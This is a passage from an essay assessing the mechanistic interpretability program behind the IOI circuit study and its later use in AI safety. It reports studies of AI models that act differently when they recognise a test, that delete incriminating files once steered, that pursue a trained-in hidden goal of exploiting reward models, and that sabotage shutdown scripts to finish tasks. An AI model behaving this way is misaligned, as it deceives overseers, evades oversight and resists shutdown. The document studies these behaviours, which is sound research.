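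Later training put more emphasis on mentoring. MATS, a program in which established researchers supervise people new to AI safety, has become an important route into the field. For a round that began in September 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice. He planned to take about 32 for five weeks of paid online work, and then about eight of those for 12 weeks in person. The eight would work in pairs, and each pair would write a paper and meet with him for an hour and a half a week. He was training far fewer people at a time than Redwood had, with much more supervision for each project.

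### Academic standing

ICLR accepted both the IOI and modular addition papers in 2023. Nanda and Lawrence Chan each describe them as jointly the first mechanistic interpretability papers at a top machine-learning conference. Chan thinks this gave the field a good deal of legitimacy, including for researchers who were drawn to it by concern about existential risk.

Conferences went on to accept more of this work. Conmy lists the paper on automated circuit discovery as a spotlight at NeurIPS 2023, and his work on SAEs for attention layers as a spotlight at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2024. NeurIPS 2025 also had a workshop on the subject. This change matters because the field had published much of its early work in blog posts, and students and academics usually need conference papers to advance their careers.

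Academic review also made the IOI paper more accurate. Chan says an early version defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the researchers had only measured whether the model scored "Mary" above "John". This is an easier test, because a model could pass it while assigning a higher probability to "the" than to either name. A critical reviewer noticed the problem, and the reviews led the team to weaken several other claims. Chan came away with a better opinion of peer review.

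The IOI paper received more than 100 citations in 14 months, which shows that people paid attention to it, but papers that criticize the circuit count as much as papers that rely on it. IOI has since become a standard test case for automatic searches, SAEs and new measures of faithfulness, so many researchers have found the paper useful, including those who concluded that its explanation was incomplete.

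The field has also grown. In July 2025, Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that it had gone from a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as MIT and Harvard, and smaller organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR AI. They include Nanda, Conmy and Heimersheim, as well as Casper, one of the program's main critics.

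It is hard to say how much of this growth came from small-circuit research. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Olah's earlier work on image models drew him into the field, and interest in language models was rising in the same years. The small-circuit papers probably helped people who were already curious get started, but the field might have grown without them.

### What the circuit researchers did next

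Arthur Conmy's career is the best example of circuit research leading to safety work. He joined Redwood in 2022 after studying mathematics at Cambridge, took part in MATS the following year, and then moved to Google DeepMind. His publications from 2022 and 2023 are mostly about circuits, and in 2024 he turned to SAEs. The topics of his more recent papers include getting models to reveal secret knowledge and finding biases in the reward models that companies use in training. According to MATS, he was one of the core engineers who first added probes to deployed versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. He has since moved to Anthropic, according to a more recent MATS profile, *Arthur Conmy*.

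Rowan Wang, the first author of the IOI paper, also went to Anthropic. He co-wrote *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether language models really believe false facts that researchers have trained into them. This matters for safety if, for example, developers want to mislead a model about something dangerous. The study compares several ways of changing a model's beliefs, which is very different work from tracing names through GPT-2 small.

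Variengien moved towards policy. He spent six months at the AI company Conjecture looking for larger-scale structure inside language models, then co-founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French non-profit. He led a project there that independently evaluates language models' safeguards, according to the OECD's profile *Alexandre Variengien*. He also lists working in the EU AI Office's AI safety unit from October 2024 to May 2025, where he helped prepare to enforce the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

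Heimersheim came from a more distant field, with a doctorate in astronomy focused on cosmology, according to the FAR.AI profile page *Stefan Heimersheim*. After the docstring study, he worked at Apollo Research, where his projects included using interpretability to detect deception in language models. He then moved to FAR.AI and later to Google DeepMind, and he co-organised the NeurIPS 2025 workshop.

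All four went on to work that bears on safety, and three moved well beyond small circuits. But they are among the program's best-known researchers, so they are a poor sample of everyone who took part. A REMIX participant who left after a month and never worked on AI again would be much harder to find.

### Whether they would have done it anyway

Some of these people were already interested in alignment before they studied a circuit. In May 2022, three months before he started at Redwood, Variengien won a prize for explaining a well-known report by the Alignment Research Center. Shlegeris had spent two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, and Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic. The small-circuit program didn't bring them into the field, though it may have made them better at their later work.

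Heimersheim is a more promising example because he had trained for a different career, in cosmology. But he may have already decided to work on AI safety before he began studying a language model's circuits, and might otherwise have joined another project.

REMIX may have recruited some people who would otherwise have done something else, since Nadeau and colleagues welcomed applicants who weren't sure they wanted to do alignment research in the long term. But the outside critics said that Redwood recruited almost exclusively from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in that movement already thought AI risk was important.

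There were also other ways to recruit people. Redwood had run a bootcamp called MLAB that taught general machine-learning engineering. Greenblatt came to Redwood to write material for MLAB and help teach it, and only later moved to interpretability.

Suppose a program trains 40 people and 15 of them later do useful safety work. If 12 of those 15 would have done equally useful work anyway, the program's contribution is three people. We would then have to subtract any better alignment work that the 40 gave up to study circuits. The result could be negative if the program mainly attracted people who were about to start something more useful.

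### More papers of the same kind

Easy entry may also have encouraged people to keep repeating the same study. Chan describes a "veritable explosion" of work that uses patching to find the part of a model behind some behaviour, and thinks it has been pretty valuable overall. In October 2022, Shlegeris was still learning from each new example, but thought it plausible that this would slow after about ten more projects. By the time he reviewed the IOI paper, Nanda thought the search for new circuits was reaching diminishing returns, though he still wanted at least ten good examples from small and medium-sized models.

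Newcomers also learn from famous papers which questions are worth asking. Chan suspects that because the early successes were on algorithmic tasks, researchers paid too little attention to memorisation and to the rough statistical rules that models also use. If so, the training biased even people who learned the methods well towards looking for tidy mechanisms.

The field's reputation may also have been better than its results justified. Greenblatt says the interpretability papers of the time led him to think researchers understood more than they did, though he concedes that he and his colleagues may not have read the papers carefully enough. If people at Redwood could get that impression while doing this research themselves, students choosing a career were probably even more likely to get it.

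### Skills that carried over

Defenders can accept much of this and still argue that the training was worthwhile. A researcher who can read a model's activations, design matched prompts and check an intervention can use those skills on problems unrelated to circuits. Conmy, in his work on probes, and Heimersheim, in his on deception, both applied their experience with model internals to problems closer to safety.

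But Conmy's case is weaker evidence than it looks. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes significantly predate mechanistic interpretability, and building one can be as simple as running a linear regression. A good engineer could learn to build one without studying circuits, so a circuit researcher's success doesn't show that studying circuits was necessary.

The habit of distrusting plausible results may be harder to learn outside small-circuit research. A researcher who remembers the IOI team's mistake with its averages will be more careful about what a safety test measures. But this benefit is hard to observe from outside, and researchers can also learn the habit from other empirical work.

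When Redwood asked participants in MLAB's second round how likely they were to recommend it, the average answer was 9.2 out of 10, but people can enjoy a well-taught course without it changing their careers. It would be more informative to compare what applicants who narrowly got into REMIX or MATS were doing a few years later with what those who narrowly missed out were doing. If equal shares of both groups were doing good safety work, the training probably made little difference to who entered the field.

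Such a comparison would still not isolate the effect of studying circuits, since any paid program with good mentors might help. To isolate it, an evaluator could compare people who trained on circuits with similar people from MLAB, or with MATS participants who worked on other safety topics. If the circuit group did better work on problems outside interpretability, that would be evidence that the skills carried over. If most of them went on to publish more circuit papers, the critics' account would look more accurate. REMIX was so small that a difference of two or three people could be chance, so a convincing answer would need records from several programs, including what people had planned to do before they applied.

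## Has any of it been used to make AI safer?

Direct use in safety work would be a clearer payoff than the indirect benefits of training. The research includes two small demonstrations of such use. The IOI team constructed sentences that cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes, and researchers used feature circuits to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Neither involved a system that a company was about to release, but AI companies have since looked inside such systems as part of their safety checks.

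### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a company's published report on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios designed to get the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model did nothing wrong in any of them. But more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

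Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with a version from earlier in its training. Several of the features whose activity on the test scenarios had increased most were related to fake or fictional content. One responded to false statements and promoted words such as "fraud" and "suspicious". The researchers selected ten features that might contribute to the model's awareness of being tested. They also made four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, they subtracted the model's activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".

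They then pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time, a technique called steering. If $h$ is an activation vector and $v$ is the chosen direction, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Too small an $\alpha$ has no visible effect, and too large a one makes the model incoherent. The researchers adjusted it by trial and error.

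Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The rate of misaligned actions rose from 0% to a maximum of 8–9%, though for most directions it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. The often-quoted figure of roughly 8% comes from the most effective of the 14 directions. Steering the model away from ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehavior was not just a result of disturbing the model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

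In one scenario, company emails showed that a compliance scan was about to expose the AI's misconduct, and that the AI could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "undergoing testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it.

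The effect varied widely between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering produced one or a few misaligned actions where there had been none. On a test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, and that a steering direction could mix awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well. In an earlier version of the model, without steering, the activity of the suspicious features predicted misbehaviour only weakly. The experiments are good evidence that recognising tests accounted for some of the model's good behaviour, but they don't show how much.

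This is close to what Olah had hoped for from auditing. Without identifying a circuit, the researchers looked inside a model before its release and learned that a test result was less reassuring than it seemed. Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism and suggests that later researchers might use circuit-finding methods to investigate it.

Small-circuit research therefore contributed mainly working methods to the audit. Like the auditors, the IOI team had compared prompts that differed in one respect, changed activations to test a guess, and checked whether other components had the same effect. Circuit researchers helped make these methods common in interpretability, but matched comparisons and control conditions are ordinary experimental practice, so Anthropic's team could have learned them elsewhere.

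Similar checks appear in other system cards. One from Anthropic includes a section on suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested, and also covers using feature activity to follow up cases where the model left out concerning information. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. These checks use features and directions but don't visibly use circuits.

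### Four teams look for a hidden goal

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had no known answer to check their conclusions against. An auditing game provides one, because one group deliberately gives a model a flaw that other groups then try to find.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the work on feature circuits, and colleagues mostly at Anthropic reported on a game of this kind. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have certain biases, and then learned to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents, which suggested a general goal rather than a list of separate habits.

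Four teams who knew nothing about this training examined the model for anything concerning. Three found the hidden goal, using methods that included examining SAE features, writing prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal, and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the goal.

That result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability. The fourth team had neither the model's internals nor its training data, which included invented documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. An auditor who found those documents would have had a large clue without examining any activations. A fairer test of interpretability would separate the two kinds of access, giving one team the internals and another the data.

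As in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers used learned features to look inside the model. They used them to see which concepts were active and decide what to investigate next, and did not need to know how the model computed its answers. This is a more modest use of the model's internals than the small-circuit program aimed for, and it has proved easier to apply.

### When reading the reasoning was enough

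Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated another alarming behaviour without examining the models' internals. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The sabotage looked as if it might reflect a drive for self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) recreated the situation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command to get each problem and submit all its answers at the end. When it asked for the third problem, it also learned that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. If it allowed the shutdown, it could not finish the task the user had set.

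The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
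| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the behaviour look worse than it was, because the strict definition counts saving results or submitting early as a failure to comply. But in the second version, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

The researchers read the model's reasoning from just after the shutdown message. Whenever the model failed to comply in the second version, this reasoning mentioned needing to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. They guessed that the prompt had not made clear which instruction took priority. When they rewrote it to make this clear, the resistance disappeared. The rewritten prompt also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, each tested in 500 episodes.

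When Palisade tried clearer instructions, some of the resistance remained. DeepMind tested Palisade's prompts and found that they worked less well than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, also reports that the clarity of the instruction mattered. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

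A reader of DeepMind's study objected that unclear instructions did not fully explain the models' behaviour. The reader argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. People worry about the same reasoning in more capable systems. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing this particular task was enough to explain the results, and that they were not evidence of a general drive to survive. They largely agree about what the models did but disagree about how worrying it is. DeepMind, too, considers the behaviour a real safety concern, because a developer can't anticipate every conflict between instructions.

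Neither the study's results nor its tools came from small-circuit research. Its method of changing one thing to test an explanation is again ordinary science. If the team had started by looking for a shutdown circuit, it would probably have spent months on a question it could mostly answer by reading and rewriting a prompt.

This worked because the model wrote down its reasons. In the Sonnet 4.5 scenario with the incriminating files, the normal response did not mention a test, so reading it would not have revealed any awareness of one. Studying a model's internals is more useful in such cases, but researchers still have to compare it with simpler methods. Redwood reported that simple baselines beat its more complicated interpretability methods at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. DeepMind's linear probes had also outperformed SAE features at recognising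 harmful requests.

### Segerie's objection

The shutdown study fits a prediction that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made in 2023. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he went through 20 ways Nanda had suggested interpretability could help with safety and rejected most of them. He mainly argued that people can probably achieve whatever they want from interpretability better without it. He predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it with ordinary prompting.

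IOI was one of his examples. He could not see how reverse-engineering that circuit would help detect deception, and he noted that even this long analysis did not explain why those two names are GPT-2 small's candidates.

Segerie also criticised a more ambitious plan called enumerative safety, in which researchers would list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous model or to one that can merely recognise a gun. Harmless parts may also be dangerous in combination. Hubinger had pointed out, in an earlier essay that Segerie quotes, that a model might cooperate simply because that is a good strategy while people are watching, without any plan for what it would do if they stopped. Researchers would then find no dangerous plan, but that would tell them little about how the model would behave unwatched.

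He preferred to build systems that reason in readable English, and to monitor that reasoning. He thought interpretability research attracted too many junior researchers who could do more good elsewhere, but he did not want the research to end.

Some replies appealed to the history of science. One reader argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it, so it is a mistake to demand a detailed plan from basic research. Segerie answered that this would justify almost any research, and that people still have to compare the prospects of different projects. His answer is persuasive for funding decisions, because an argument that applies equally to every unexplored subject gives a funder no reason to choose this one.

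A researcher at Google DeepMind gave a more specific defence, that interpretability could create new abilities for other safety methods to use. After a worrying incident, for example, it might help people find out whether a model had been deceptive, exploited a badly specified goal, or lacked a relevant fact. The later shutdown study was roughly this kind of investigation, but the model's written reasoning was enough.

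Hubinger's reply to Segerie has held up best. He argued that researchers would probably need interpretability to build good safety evaluations, which might become the main tool for governing AI. Two years later, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to investigate a weakness in its own evaluations. Segerie could fairly respond that the model said in most of the scenarios that it was being tested, so anyone reading its answers would already have been suspicious. He could add that the remedy is more realistic tests, which Anthropic also calls for. But reading the transcripts could not show whether the model's suspicion affected its behaviour, and the steering experiments gave some evidence that it did.

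That is a good defence of looking inside models, but a much weaker one of the small-circuit program, because the Sonnet 4.5 researchers did not need to know how GPT-2 small picks a name, or how any other circuit works. Segerie's question about IOI and deception still has no convincing direct answer.

### How much of a model must people explain?

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, published in December 2023, is a dialogue between Greenblatt and Shlegeris from Redwood, Nanda, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Nanda agreed with the Redwood researchers that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for practical purposes outside the field, but they disagreed about how complete an explanation had to be before it became useful.

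The Redwood side argued that ruling out deception in a large model might require explaining about 99% of its performance. They applied to real models the same reasoning as in Chan's example, where a high score leaves out a model's most advanced abilities. They measured performance as improvement over a very crude predictor, such as one that uses only word frequencies. They estimated that a model with less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance on this measure is no better than GPT-3.5, so explaining 90% might explain nothing specific to GPT-4. The speaker said the numbers needed checking, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

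Nanda found the argument compelling but did not accept the conclusion. He thought the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right, so explaining those places could be valuable even if most of the model remained unexplained. He also suspected that some of the missing performance came from clumsy ablations, which can give a correct explanation a poor score. The Redwood side asked why he would blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong.

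Both sides identified real problems, but a single percentage can't distinguish between them. If an explanation recovers 70% of a component's effect, the other 30% could be damage caused by the test or a second function that nobody has noticed. Only an unnoticed function would be alarming in a safety audit.

Copy suppression, an account of one attention head, was Nanda's best example of explaining what a component does on all kinds of text. The explanation recovered about 77% of the head's effect, but a more specific version, which also restricted the information that could determine where the head attended, recovered only 30–40%. The Redwood side did not consider that a complete explanation and said the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability". Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic about interpretability if he became convinced that it needed 99%, because he expected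 models to contain a great many untidy heuristics.

In a comment on Segerie's essay, Greenblatt had described what full success might involve. Even if human concepts made an explanation a thousand times shorter than the model, explaining a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. People would then need a way to search those pages for the answer to a question such as whether the model is deceptive.

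The Redwood side also suggested a practical test. Researchers would pick a task that a large model does far better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add this explanation to the small model. The goal would be to close 80% of the performance gap. This test avoids the problem with percentages, because knowledge that both models already have doesn't help close the gap.

Other uses need a much less complete explanation. Nanda wanted projects that would find out why models refuse requests or make things up, and use the answer to change that behaviour. A partial explanation can be enough for this, since anyone can check whether the behaviour changed. It might also help to separate "this is true" from "people believe this", much as feature circuits separated profession from gender. But a researcher looking for "this is true" in a large model might find thousands of features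 that all somewhat resemble it, with no clear way to choose between them.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit needed even less, because its researchers were trying to show that a problem existed. One direction that reliably changed the model's behaviour was enough for that, whatever else the network was doing. Showing that no problem exists is much harder. The researchers looked for features related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training and found none, but warned that these experiments were "far from airtight". The SAE may have missed such a feature, or the model may deceive people in a way that no single feature represents. A nearly complete explanation of the model could help settle the question, but no circuit study of a language model has come close to one.

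## How practitioners later judged the program

Around the start of 2024, Buck Shlegeris reviewed causal scrubbing, a method he had helped develop at Redwood, as part of the forum LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2022. He thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond a toy, and he didn't expect interpretability research ever to do so.

He still thought causal scrubbing was a solid intellectual contribution and that its score was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation captures. But he thought it mainly contributed the negative results that led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He was glad Redwood made that decision and wished it had never tried to produce faithful explanations or researched interpretability at all.

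Shlegeris thought these results had changed few minds elsewhere. The method was annoying to implement and made explanations look bad, so researchers had little incentive to get it working. He also thought the field paid too little attention to whether its explanations were faithful, and admitted that Redwood had failed to persuade many people that a low score mattered. He advised anyone working with model internals to test their methods on practical problems instead, such as detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

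### How Redwood lost confidence

Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe the change of mind more fully in their podcast, which Redwood Research published in January 2026. Editing took about five months, so the podcast reflects their views in mid-2025. They say they changed their minds in late 2022. Causal scrubbing was giving low scores to explanations they had believed, which Shlegeris says shook them a little. Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was" had also suggested that even very small models rely on many minor effects.

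They also struggled to say what the explanations would be for. In December 2022, during a week's break in the REMIX training program, Shlegeris asked himself whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and Greenblatt tried to list problems that nobody could solve without working on a model's internals. Even for those problems, the natural first project often didn't involve the kind of human-readable explanation they had been trying to produce.

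Low scores alone might have led them to look for better explanations, but they also came to doubt that they needed such explanations, so they had little reason to go on. They were less certain about the field as a whole. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptical side conceded in its opening statement that it is hard to be very confident that a new field won't work, and counted early results on learned features as somewhat encouraging.

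On the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt also suggest why the explanations might stay poor. Biologists can describe a cell in terms of proteins because the parts of a protein are attached to each other, and so interact far more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that neural networks have no comparable units, in which case any description simpler than the network's own arithmetic would leave out a lot. This would fit the experience of researchers who replaced attention heads with learned features and still couldn't explain much of the behaviour, although poor tools could produce the same result. Greenblatt says their suspicion doesn't mean there is no hope.

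### What they would have done instead

Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability. He would rather the team had spent the time thinking about how quickly AI might advance and what the safety plan should be. He believes they would then have reached their later conclusions sooner and done quite different research.

He also regrets that Redwood demanded too clear a path from each project to some final use. He thinks the team should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting what they saw. They could have tested simple hypotheses about networks with straightforward measurements, and stopped if they had learned nothing from a surprising number of small findings. Greenblatt recalls that they instead spent much of their time developing methods and tested them only a little.

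Shlegeris had encouraged Rowan Wang to find the biggest circuit ever, so IOI was not a microscope project of this kind. He still thinks the result helped the field, if only by showing that things won't always work as nicely as people would like. He says interpretability may be worth doing for reasons other than Redwood's original ones, but he doesn't want the new reasons to obscure the failure of the original goal. He thinks he and Greenblatt care more than most people about keeping track of such changes in rationale.

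Greenblatt says the field's goals have shifted. He cites Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views, in which success meant turning a whole network into readable code, and asks whether people have given up on that goal. He thinks some of the papers Redwood relied on had specific flaws, and others gave the impression that researchers understood more than they did. He also worries that some people at Anthropic have planned as if interpretability would solve most safety problems, without working out what that would require.

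Greenblatt concedes that it is unclear what people originally meant, and the claims in the small-circuit papers were often more modest than people's hopes for the research. Wang and colleagues listed gaps in their circuit and claimed only to have evidence that understanding large models was feasible. But Greenblatt's complaint has some support even in their case, because reviewers had to get the team to weaken several claims in an earlier draft.

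He would still like to see some research on model internals. People can study how crows make decisions without knowing how crow neurons work, he says, and researchers could similarly study how language models pursue goals. One tool he suggests is activation patching, which was one of the program's main methods, but applied to large parts of a model rather than at the program's finer level of detail. He points out that in Anthropic's auditing games, noticing which features were active has so far been enough, and he suspects that much weaker tools would have worked too.

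### Nanda and Chan on the IOI study

Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan assessed the IOI work in the same LessWrong review. Nanda voted 9 and Chan voted 4, but they largely agreed about what the study had achieved. They credited it with showing that patching could uncover a circuit in a real language model, and with helping the field gain a place at a leading conference. They also valued it for teaching and noted how many later circuit studies it had prompted.

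Nanda and Chan differed over the decision to study a single kind of sentence. Nanda thought this was a promising alternative to working out what a component does on all text. He conceded that the results would be less useful, but thought they might be enough to explain a particular failure, such as why Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to make users doubt what they knew. Chan thought the choice was understandable in one of the earliest studies of its kind, but still considered it a weakness.

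Nanda also gave more weight to the study's surprises. He had not expected backup heads, and the negative heads led directly to the copy suppression study, which he supervised. He noted that one example is enough to show that such heads exist. Chan was more concerned with how much the explanation covered and how misleading a high score can be.

I think each is right about the question they put first. Researchers who want to know what to look for inside a network have learned something from IOI, but auditors who need a complete account have mainly learned how hard it is to get one. Chan was also fair about the timing. The IOI team could not have used causal scrubbing to discover how incomplete its circuit was, because the IOI results helped inspire the method.

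Nanda and Chan also disagreed about peer review. Nanda found the paper hard to read and guessed that trying to satisfy reviewers had made it worse. Chan, who had helped write the replies to those reviewers, thought their criticism had made the paper's claims more accurate.

### Google DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering

Nanda's hopes for circuits fell over the next two years. By mid-2024 he saw little value in more studies like IOI, done by hand on small models. He was still keen on circuits built from SAE features, work on larger models, and automating the explanation of components, and he considered SAEs one of the field's most promising tools. After interviewing him in 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reported that Nanda's most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". A link post about the conversation, *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, quotes Nanda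 as saying that he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. He added that interpretability had already produced things useful for safety.

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists eight authors for the post. Three of them, Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, had worked together on copy suppression, so this was partly a reassessment by people who had done small-circuit research themselves.

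Part of the team's reasoning is that recent models show behaviour researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests and acting differently in them. Researchers can also now give models known flaws for use in auditing games. This change partly excuses the choices people made in 2022, when GPT-2 small was a reasonable place to learn and few models did anything alarming enough to study, but similar studies are harder to excuse today.

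The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. SAEs still missed part of what they were meant to describe. Networks designed to be interpretable remained too expensive for leading models. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, and standard circuit methods don't work well when an answer depends on so many steps, each with some randomness.

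Another obstacle on the team's list is self-repair, which the IOI team had encountered when it removed the name mover heads. A discovery of the small-circuit program thus became one reason for a major laboratory to stop pursuing the program's larger goal. This was useful to people deciding where to spend research effort, though it was the opposite of what many had hoped for.

In the post, the team also thanks Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Chan, Casper, Jacob Steinhardt (a co-author of the IOI study) and others for making similar points earlier and influencing them. Shlegeris had recommended judging methods by practical tasks nearly two years before. His ideas evidently reached people outside Redwood, but the team doesn't mention causal scrubbing in the acknowledgement, so it is unclear how much that method's low scores contributed.

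### What the team does now

Google DeepMind recommends that researchers choose an important goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a "proxy task" on today's models that would show progress towards it. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Google DeepMind also recommends trying simple methods first, such as rewriting the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and turning to complicated ones only when those fail.

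The team came to value such tasks partly through its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely they could reconstruct activations. After the first six months, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs would lead to a generally interpretable description of a model. Practical tasks produced clearer results, many of them disappointing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda also said that case studies had strongly influenced his thinking.

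The team still welcomes exploratory research but advises people to begin in what it calls a robustly useful setting. Such a setting resembles important features of future systems and is likely to produce useful discoveries whichever safety plan turns out to be right. Examples include models that reason at length and real cases of deception. The team leaves out toy models and GPT-2 small because it thinks researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't occur in leading models. It says projects on small models can be great, but it wants a more convincing argument for them.

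IOI would do better by these standards than its choice of model suggests. The team behind the standards accepts successful prediction as a proxy task and specifically mentions handmade inputs that test a researcher's understanding. The IOI team's distractor sentences were inputs of this kind. But IOI lacks a convincing connection between the model's choice of a name and a safety goal.

The post describes networks as having some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Greenblatt had reached much the same conclusion from his study of "is" and "was". The DeepMind team is willing to work with the clear structure and ignore the messy rules, or at least limit their influence. But Redwood had been asking what it would take to rule out deception, and the messy rules could be the part that matters for that,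 so the two groups could agree on what a partial explanation covers and still disagree about whether it succeeded.

The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't claim that it is useless or should stop. It says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Its advice is for the next researcher deciding what to work on. To the objection that it is just giving up, the team replies that it may technically be giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but that it feels good about its progress towards safe AI.

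Other researchers have similar complaints. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* to making interpretability more actionable finds that many studies use oversimplified tasks and small models, and that researchers rarely compare their methods rigorously with simpler ones such as prompting. It attributes this partly to academic incentives, since people often dismiss application-focused work as mere engineering. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability, so the new approach already extended well beyond one team.

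### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than his team. He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few of its values. Each experiment provides a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks a full explanation would have a similar advantage when a model's behaviour fits more than one account of its motives, such as when it might be scheming.

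Gao also argues that understanding lasts longer. Future systems will probably differ a lot from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of telling when it will stop working. This is a good reason to want deep explanations, but small-circuit studies have not usually provided the lasting understanding his argument depends on. The short account of IOI failed when the sentences changed, and copy suppression heads had the opposite effect on the task in another family of models.

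Gao thinks researchers are getting closer. The IOI circuit's 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. Gao says his team's weight-sparse networks can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is awkward because the IOI team explained a network that already existed. He guesses that people could extend the technique to existing models.

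Gao sees IOI as an early result that later work can improve on. He hopes to see a fully interpretable network as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Researchers might learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Even if the methods for small networks never work directly on leading models, they could reveal patterns that make better methods possible.

Gao and Shlegeris both think researchers have little incentive to use strict tests. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones, and that nobody wants to publish a result that looks no better than earlier ones. Shlegeris had blamed a similar incentive for the neglect of causal scrubbing. Gao thinks the field should reward rigour and work towards passing harder tests. Shlegeris thinks very faithful explanations are out of reach, so he no longer cares much how people measure them. The DeepMind team doubts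 that a better score on such tests is worth much unless it also helps with a task.

One reader replied to Gao that a person could never hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that answering even a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changed the answer. The reader had once hoped people could get fairly reliable answers without such proof, but thought self-repair and negative heads made this difficult in practice. The reader still wanted ambitious work to continue as part of a varied research effort.

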